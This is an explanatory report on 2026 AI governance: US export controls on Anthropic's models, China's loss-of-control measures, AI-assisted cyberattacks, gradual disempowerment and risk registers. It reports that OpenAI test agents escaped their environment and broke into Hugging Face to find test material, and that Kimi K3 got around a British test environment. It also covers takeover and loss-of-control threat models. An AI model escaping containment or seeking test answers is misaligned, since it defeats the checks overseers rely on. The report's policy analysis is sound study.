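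Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found a serious danger or lost patience with the company.

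Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days. It had agreed to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It could offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

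OpenAI had planned an open release of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it offered them only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that federal officials had vetted the partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly.

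### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argued at length in August, and again in Lawfare in October, that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. The system developed in steps. The shutdown of Anthropic's models showed other developers what could happen to them, and OpenAI then held back its release until officials approved.

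The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a developer in the programme may share a model with a foreign government.

The government says the programme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. The disclaimer covers only one section of the order and does not stop the Commerce Department from using older powers over exports, so the Center for American Progress goes too far in calling the shutdown a stark contradiction of the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress the decision had not needed a review by other agencies. If the disclaimer is this narrow, it also gives developers very little protection.

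The June letter required a licence only for exports. A company that sells physical goods can stop shipping them abroad and keep selling at home. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so in effect it needed the export licence to offer the model to anyone.

OpenAI's cooperation is weaker evidence. A developer might delay a release because it fears punishment, but RUSI notes that giving the government early access can also help a company win contracts. The best test of Conner's argument would come if a developer declined to take part and released a very capable model anyway. If officials did nothing, the argument would look much weaker.

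Both sides of the licensing dispute accept some government power over dangerous models. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict one, and Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. They disagree mainly about secrecy. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that older export rules published their thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its duties without learning how officials would test its product.

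### China's measures

Chinese regulators had written about loss of control well before Mythos. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea to an official safety framework of September 2024, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later regulators added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 they issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

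Chinese officials also began to describe American models as a threat. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as potentially serious dangers to the computer networks that China's essential services depend on.

In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US had cut off that kind of access in June. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public, so it would not restrict the published open models that Chinese companies have promoted abroad. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country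 would speed up legislation on AI and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

The warning about human survival appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even endanger humanity's survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), which suggests that its publication was deliberate.

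jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for AI development to slow down. The warning takes up one sentence. Qing Yuan gives more space to unequal access, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay also criticises "individual countries" for treating too much of AI as a security matter and imposing export controls on their own, a month after China had proposed some itself.

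### What security tools can reach

RUSI's analysis calls the American measures "securitisation". In security studies, this means that officials present an issue as a threat so grave and urgent that a small group may decide on exceptional measures without the usual public debate. The UK had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent had shifted its work towards national security.

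This paradigm is more convincing as an explanation because much of it is older than frontier AI. The Commerce Department's export bureau has controlled encryption software for decades. When a company offered a model that officials thought dangerous, the bureau already had a procedure that could take effect within hours, while a new law might have taken years. The procedure fit poorly because in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to the Harvard Law Review. Officials used the procedure anyway, as we would expect from Ocasio's theory, because it was already available.

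Secrecy lets testers use actual attack methods without teaching them to criminals, and it lets a developer show officials an unfinished model without informing competitors. But it also keeps out people who could correct a mistake. The cybersecurity experts who disputed the finding about Fable 5 could do so only after the shutdown. Before the false alarm over Iraq, army specialists had likewise misjudged some aluminium tubes because they had not checked the specifications of Iraq's rockets.

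Export controls can restrict a company that keeps its model on its own computers. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they cannot recall a model whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls it. Export controls can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times.

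That intrusion is a good test of the approach because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to the series that the government had cleared for release days earlier. OpenAI had lowered the agents' safety limits to measure their full ability to attack, and they escaped from the test environment to find material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?"), a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan (2026) compares them to an exam candidate who breaks into the teacher's office to look for the answers. A review of who may use a model after release would not have prevented the intrusion, which involved no foreign or criminal user, and the executive order places no conditions on how developers run their own tests.

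Tests for weapons-related abilities also don't measure what happens when many people depend on the same model. An agency that considers only what an enemy could do with a model has no reason to track which services rely on it. The shutdown was a small common-cause failure, since every customer lost Fable 5 on the same evening. It did little lasting damage, partly because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. If officials had withdrawn a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, the order might have disrupted more services than the flaw it was meant to address.

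### How far the two governments agree

In July the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which claims that the major powers are beginning to agree on AI's worst dangers. It lists four: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. These closely match the four risks that every signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must assess. The article promotes a report in favour of an international compact, and stressing agreement supports that case.

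Cyberattack is the only risk that appears in both the American order and the Qiushi essay. The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would fall outside it. Qing Yuan's list of security risks in the essay includes cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and military AI that could escalate a conflict too fast for people to intervene, but not biological weapons.

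Comparing just two documents understates the agreement. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Chinese scholars had discussed the same subject in February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to a Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Both governments have an interest in stopping terrorists, and neither has to give up an advantage over the other to do so.

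The United States and China agree much less about who is to blame for the other dangers. Washington cut off foreigners' access to Mythos, while China's state security minister saw Mythos as an American threat to Chinese infrastructure. Zhong Yan blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on America's lax attitude to safety. Yet in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British government test environment, so the problem is hardly confined to one country's policy.

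The United States and China have taken little joint action. By September the US had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI accidents, but Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, said that nobody had settled how serious an accident would have to be to require notice. Neither country joined an AI safety statement by more than twenty others, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail. Officials in both countries say they fear roughly the same risks, but they have not yet agreed to act on that shared list.

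### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers had adapted software that security staff use to probe their own networks. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that they got in through default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, rather than through newly discovered flaws or known ones that victims had failed to patch.

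An attack can become common without becoming cleverer. A criminal who wants money will try one if

s × G > c,

where s is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of gaining £20,000, so it is worth £200 on average. If it takes £1,000 of a skilled person's time, few criminals will bother. If an AI agent can make the attempt for £5, it is worth trying against every organisation in the country. Now suppose those organisations replace their default passwords and the chance of success falls to 0.02%. An attempt is then worth £4, and even the automated attack no longer pays. Withholding the most capable models would change none of these figures if attackers can use cheaper ones. Hostile states may attack without expecting a profit, so the calculation applies less well to them.

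The finding supports RUSI's complaint that attention to the frontier can distract governments from basic security. It also went beyond the NCSC's own forecast. The agency expected the most important change by 2027 to come from AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. It also predicted more attacks on systems that lacked the latest patches, but many of the autumn's victims had weaknesses that no patch would have fixed.

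Governments could reply that attackers used simple methods because safeguards and restrictions had kept them from using the best models. The NCSC's report cannot rule this out, and it covers only attacks that were detected, which skilled intruders are the most likely to avoid. In its annual report, the agency still expected Russia, China and other hostile states to use AI to attack British infrastructure repeatedly over the next two years, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. So the finding is a reason to spend more on ordinary defences, but not to stop testing frontier models.

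The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, GCHQ, so a security mandate does not prevent an agency from noticing basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords. Its staff learn about these from victims. They received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, and 337 of these needed their help, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Under the American order, by contrast, the NSA's director judges models by their performance on a classified test. Officials will learn from this test what the models can do, but not about the weaknesses that victims report.

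The American order also covers basic defence. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate the repair of software flaws. It provides no new money and tells officials to look for funds in existing grant programmes. Such help would probably have stopped more of the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn than withdrawing Fable 5 could have.

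## Gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state

Some researchers think people could lose control of their societies without any of the attacks that security agencies watch for, or the runs and crashes that financial authorities watch for. Companies and governments would hand one task after another to AI because it worked better or cost less. Eventually economies and governments could run without most people, and those in charge would have little reason to look after the population. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think it could end in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential.

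### Why institutions serve people

The argument's first premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People partly steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

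In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and can afford it because they are paid for their own work. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would gain less by making what workers want.

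A company would struggle to rely less on AI than its rivals do, because checking every decision its AI made would make it slower than them. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that do not apply to software. If students and firms expect AI to take over a skill, they may stop investing in that skill, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting any human community. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, the text entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the persona after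 a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and mostly people spread the text, so Sydney is only a weak example of what the paper describes.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend rights, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. AI could supply the revenue, the administration and much of the force that governments now get from people.

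Each loss of influence would make the others harder to correct. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Fixing one loss can also cause another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people no longer need wages, but they rely on the goodwill of a government that needs them less than before.

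In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an accident, a malicious user or an AI system that seeks power.

### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a government can spend €10 billion on schools, which will eventually raise wages by €40 billion. If it taxes wages at 30%, it gets back

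0.3 × €40 billion = €12 billion,

so the schools pay for themselves even if ministers care only about revenue. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the same schooling raises wages by only €4 billion. The government gets back €1.2 billion, and it will build the schools only if ministers want educated citizens for some other reason.

Citizens also lose a way to object when the government depends less on taxing their wages. If taxes on wages supply 80% of its revenue, a month-long strike by half the workforce costs it about 3.3% of a year's revenue (0.8 × 0.5 × 1/12). If taxes on AI companies replace most of that money, so that taxes on wages supply only 5%, the same strike costs it about 0.2%.

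Some governments already need little tax from their people because they get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Citizens of these rentier states tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long shared oil money through public jobs and subsidies. Most citizens there live in reasonable comfort but have little political power, so their situation is much closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute.

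Oil wealth does not determine whether a country is democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, and Venezuela was one for about forty years while oil paid for much of its government. Many other oil states were autocracies before the oil money arrived. Norway's case suggests that institutions built while a government depends on its taxpayers can outlast that dependence, at least for some decades.

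AI might weaken citizens more than oil has, because an oil state still needs people to staff its police and ministries. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, concludes that large-scale automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracies most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. But many countries have no large AI company to tax, and if wages fell there, the government would become poor rather than independent of its citizens.

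### Collapse after many small failures

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also thinks a catastrophe could build up slowly, but expects it to end differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

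Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have ruined public debate, household devices are vulnerable to criminals, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and distrust worsens the unrest that follows. Governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

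A simple model shows how a shock and slow damage combine. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100. Each year small failures reduce that capacity by 8 and repairs restore 5, so it falls by 3. A blackout of size 50 in year 10 does no lasting harm, because the capacity is still 70. The same blackout in year 20 exceeds the remaining 40 and causes a collapse. Investigators would probably blame the blackout, although the society had survived an identical one ten years earlier.

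Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario makes a global catastrophe plausible, but she does not explain why survivors could never rebuild.

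The danger may be harder to notice in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, because there may never be a disaster and economic output could grow throughout. Kasirzadeh's account ends with a disaster that everyone can see.

### Were institutions aligned with people to begin with?

An economy's need for labour protects workers only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, but treated them appallingly because they could force them to work. The need for labour also does not fully explain why governments spend so much on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners vote, and younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Votes and sympathy evidently explain part of this spending, and neither disappears when a machine takes over someone's work.

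Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this. They acknowledge that institutions have caused terrible harm, and claim only that institutions' dependence on people has limited that harm. For example, a regime that starved its whole workforce would soon have had nobody to fight or farm.

According to a 2026 forum critique, their mechanism is right but they start from too healthy a society. If people already struggle to recognise when institutions fail them, they will hand over decisions sooner and resist less. The critique cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. The critique also cites a survey in which the share of American adults in the lowest literacy groups rose from 19% in 2017 to 28%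 in 2023.

If the critique is right, there is less time to respond than the original paper implies. But the study by Gilens and Page also supports part of the paper. In the years it covered, most Americans still had schools, roads and jobs, even though majorities often lost on policy. We would expect this if their work protected their interests better than their votes did, and it makes the loss of that work more worrying.

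### Could owners, voters or obedient AI stop the process?

The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that someone will own the AI. If wages vanish, the income goes to shareholders, who are people and can have capable AI invest it for them. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group of owners and officials would keep theirs. The post's guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

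This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is little comfort to anyone outside the small group. The post accepts that markets and competition could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it. Owning capital may not be enough to keep power, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but later lost influence to entrepreneurs.

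Competition could wear down careful owners in a similar way. Suppose they hold 90% of all wealth and earn 5% a year because they supervise their AI closely, while careless owners hold 10% and earn 8%. If everyone reinvests everything, the careless owners' wealth catches up after t years, where

(1.08 / 1.05)ᵗ = 9, so t ≈ 78.

If careless owners earned 20% instead, they would catch up in a little over 16 years. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much supervision costs, which nobody yet knows. It also depends on whether careful owners can persuade governments to make supervision compulsory. The post argues that they could, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI.

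Owners might protect ordinary people because they need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, tests this idea in a formal model. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, and one owner controls the efficient way of making each good. AI replaces all skilled workers, so everyone earns the same basic wage. Owners control policy and may tax their own profits to pay everyone an income. The number of goods each person can then afford is

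n = w / (p − τ(p − k)),

where w is the wage, p the price of a good, k the cost of making it and τ the tax rate on profits. With w = 100, p = 1, k = 0.5 and no tax, people buy 100 goods. The owner of the 125th good sells nothing, and would prefer a tax of 40%, which gives each person another 25 to spend and raises n to 125. The owner of the 50th good already sells to everyone and wants no tax at all.

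If a single owner decides, the result depends on what that owner sells. If owners compete by lobbying, those who make necessities have larger markets and can offer politicians more, so the tax falls to zero. The model shows that owners' need for customers protects people only up to a point, but it assumes that ordinary people have no say, and real voters might well demand the payments.

Companies may keep replacing workers even when they know that automation will lose them customers, according to a model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). Suppose replacing a worker saves a company €20,000 a year, and the worker's lost spending costs 100 companies, including that one, €250 each in profit. The company gains €19,750, while the 100 companies together make a net loss of €5,000. Each company therefore keeps replacing workers, and all end up poorer. In the model, only a tax on the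 automation itself removes the problem; basic income, retraining and taxes on capital income do not.

AI that follows instructions could warn people about such traps and help them negotiate. The discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong is mostly about whether this would be enough. Sceptics ask why voters would let politicians starve them, or why shareholders would let a company ruin them, if each had a capable and honest adviser. One reply is that people want incompatible things. Someone may ask an assistant for a comfortable life and no gloomy talk about the future, and an assistant that obeys will not warn them. Even good advisers might fail to negotiate an end to an arms race if each side gains by cheating. Much of the disagreement is about whether such bargains become easier or harder when everyone involved gets smarter, which nobody knows.

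### Could people reverse it?

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a loss of human influence is a permanent catastrophe only if people have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. A parliament that lets AI draft its laws still has such a means if it can understand the drafts, reject them and hire people to write others.

People might lose skills they need as they delegate more tasks to AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human ability H and the share of tasks people delegate D, both between 0 and 1. Ability decays as people delegate more, and they delegate more when AI is better than they are. Learning depends on H × (1 − D), because people learn by building on what they know and by doing tasks themselves. With H = 0.8 and D = 0.2 the product is 0.64, but with H = 0.2 and D = 0.9 it is 0.02, so learning is 32 times slower. While AI falls short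 of the highest human ability, the model can settle either with skilled people who delegate little or with unskilled people who delegate everything. It can get stuck in the unskilled state because it assumes that people learn only by doing the work. But pilots practise in simulators, and a society could pay people to practise other skills in the same way.

Some past regimes fell partly because soldiers refused to fire on citizens, but automated police and armies might carry out such orders. If citizens could neither strike effectively nor rebel, they would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls those machines.

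Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let matters go that far. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that change provokes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects the EU, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely.

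Jedlička's criticism applies well to the early stages, while workers can still disrupt production. It applies less well to later stages, since the screenwriters had leverage only because studios needed their scripts. He himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay independent of those that automate faster and grow richer. Still, the argument that the loss of influence would be permanent rests on a strong assumption that every form of resistance will fail in every major country.

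### What the employment figures show

The clearest early sign would be a fall in the demand for human work. In a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

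These results are compatible, because employers may be replacing some of the tasks they used to give beginners while keeping experienced staff, and a weak market for young workers may also have other causes. In the Canadian case, a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs would have blamed AI for a fall that also happened in other jobs. Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable.

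None of these studies measures influence. A young graduate without a job can still vote, and one with a job may do little more than approve an AI system's decisions. Healthy wages would not refute the argument either. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce in simplified form, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before it takes over the rest. Rising and falling wages both fit the theory, so it is hard to test early on. A better test is whether labour's share of income falls, and whether governments then spend less on schools or become less responsive to voters. If the labour share fell a long way and governments did neither, the argument would be much weaker.

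### Why institutions may not notice

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests postponing much of the work on this problem, because a slow change gives people time to understand it and respond. But they will respond in time only if somebody notices it.

Suppose the labour share of income usually moves up or down by about one percentage point a year at random, and AI now lowers it by a further 0.3 points a year. After n years the trend has lowered it by 0.3n, while random movements typically add up to about √n. An economist who waits until the fall is twice the size of the typical random movement will wait until

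0.3n = 2√n, or n ≈ 44 years.

If AI lowered the share by one point a year, detecting the decline would take only four years. These figures are invented, but they show that the slowest loss of influence would be the hardest to detect, even though it would leave the most time to act.

No value of the labour share marks when people have lost control, so officials could not tell from even a clear trend when to act. Kasirzadeh argues that monitors should watch for critical thresholds but does not say where they are. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can intervene when a bank's capital falls below a legal minimum.

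There may also be no event to investigate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Baumgartner and Jones argue that an issue often reaches political leaders after a dramatic event changes how people see it. A ministry that replaces its caseworkers with software produces no such event, and may be praised for shorter queues.

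Finally, no agency is responsible for the whole problem. A labour ministry counts jobs, a tax authority counts revenue, and a media regulator handles complaints about broadcasts. The EU's AI Office asks whether a particular model is dangerous, and its Code does not require every provider to assess concentration of power. Each could truthfully report that nothing alarming had happened in its own field. Kasirzadeh describes a related "risk fragmentation problem", in which researchers and regulators use separate frameworks for social and existential risks and so miss dangers that build up between them.

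She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest what such bodies could measure, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Ordinary national accounts would not show AI's share of the economy, because they record AI's earnings as the profit of the company that owns it.

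Once these figures were collected, someone would still need the job of combining them and the authority to act on them. Before 2008 the Federal Reserve's committee had much of the relevant information about mortgages, securities and banks, but discussed each subject separately. Carvalho (2025) sees competition policy and changes to political institutions as important remedies, and most governments already have a competition authority. It could block a merger that gave one AI company too much power, but it would have no case against a thousand competing companies that each replaced their staff with AI.

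## How experts and risk registers rank AI, and why they disagree

Most agencies watch one kind of danger, so governments and companies use surveys and risk registers to compare different kinds. AI's place in these rankings varies widely. In late 2025, leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked harm from AI 30th out of 33 global risks for the next two years. A panel of AI experts, asked no more than a few months later, thought there was more than a one in five chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. The British government treats AI as a long-term problem and does not score it alongside floods and pandemics.

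A ranking is best treated as a measure of what the people surveyed were worried about at the time. The result depends on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, publishes a ranking of global risks each January. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, it surveyed academics, executives, officials and others in its network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, after removing duplicates and responses from people who spent less than two minutes on the survey.

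All respondents used the same list of 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". They chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also scored the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

AI ranked 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. No other risk rose as far between the two-year and ten-year rankings. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents thought AI's dangers were still distant, or saw them as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranked 2nd over two years and cyber insecurity 6th. If respondents counted AI's effects under those headings, listing the risks separately lowered AI's own rank.

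It seems odd that AI came 8th for 2026 but 30th for a period that includes 2026. The wording of the questions probably explains this. A small group of very worried people can lift a risk when each person names only one, but has little effect on an average. Suppose 10% of respondents give AI a severity of 7 and the other 90% give it 3. Its average is

0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4,

which is lower than that of a risk that everyone scores 3.5 and nobody fears most. The first-choice ranking has its own weakness. Only 4% of respondents named AI, or about 52 people, and 3% named cyber insecurity, or about 39, so a handful of different answers could have changed the order.

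The survey also closed more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Financial authorities raised their estimates of cyber risk within weeks of that announcement, too quickly for an annual survey to capture. Opinion varied by country. In a separate survey, business executives in 20 countries ranked AI among their country's five biggest risks over the next two years, and those in three countries ranked it first.

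The World Economic Forum's writers sound more worried about AI than its respondents. In a chapter on the coming decade, they describe loss of control to AI as "the ultimate threat to societies" and warn that human influence could erode in small steps. They add that using AI agents to develop better AI agents could speed up progress until regulators cannot keep up. Some forecasters now expect that to happen within the same two-year period for which respondents ranked AI 30th.

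### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified assessment that led officials to plan for influenza before COVID-19. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess each risk. As they did before COVID-19, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, leaving out highly unlikely extremes, and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. The grid has five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five impact levels, from minor to catastrophic. The impact level depends on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services.

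Officials also estimate likelihood over different periods, using five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because attackers' methods change faster. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of the accident over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, which puts it in the 5–25% band. The chance of the attack over two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, which puts it in the band below. A reader who compares the two on the grid could easily conclude that the accident is more likely.

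The grid covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that require an emergency response. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, describes 26 such risks without scoring them, because estimates of probability and impact work less well for lasting, systemic problems. An engineer can estimate the chance that a river will rise above a certain height in the next five years, but the automation of office work has no single date and no obvious threshold at which it becomes a disaster.

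The drawback of this separation is that a minister can use the grid to compare a pandemic with a power cut, but not to compare either with AI. The chronic analysis covers biased decisions, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and the possibility that AI will reduce income tax revenue, which the Bank of England largely leaves out of its work on AI. It does not discuss people losing control of AI.

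In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis received a written question about whether the next edition of the Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government keeps such scenarios in a separate departmental register of AI risks.

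The method does not require this. It cannot accommodate a gradual loss of human influence, but a sudden loss of control would fit the acute category well. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened the same month the Register appeared, had a date, a victim and a known cause. Officials could write a scenario in which agents escape from a developer's test and disrupt the cloud services that hospitals use, then estimate its likelihood and impact. They already do something similar for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which they give a 5–25% chance over five years.

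AI influences the Register indirectly. Officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The 2026 edition added seven risks: a failure of digital resilience, an attack on data infrastructure, an accidental disruption of it, a cyberattack on water supplies, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) reported that the changes partly reflected AI's role in making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

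This approach works if AI makes each attack a little more likely independently of the others, but less well if AI is a common cause. If one new model made ten kinds of attack easier in the same week, the emergency services would have to deal with several at once, but the grid would still show ten separate risks, each slightly higher.

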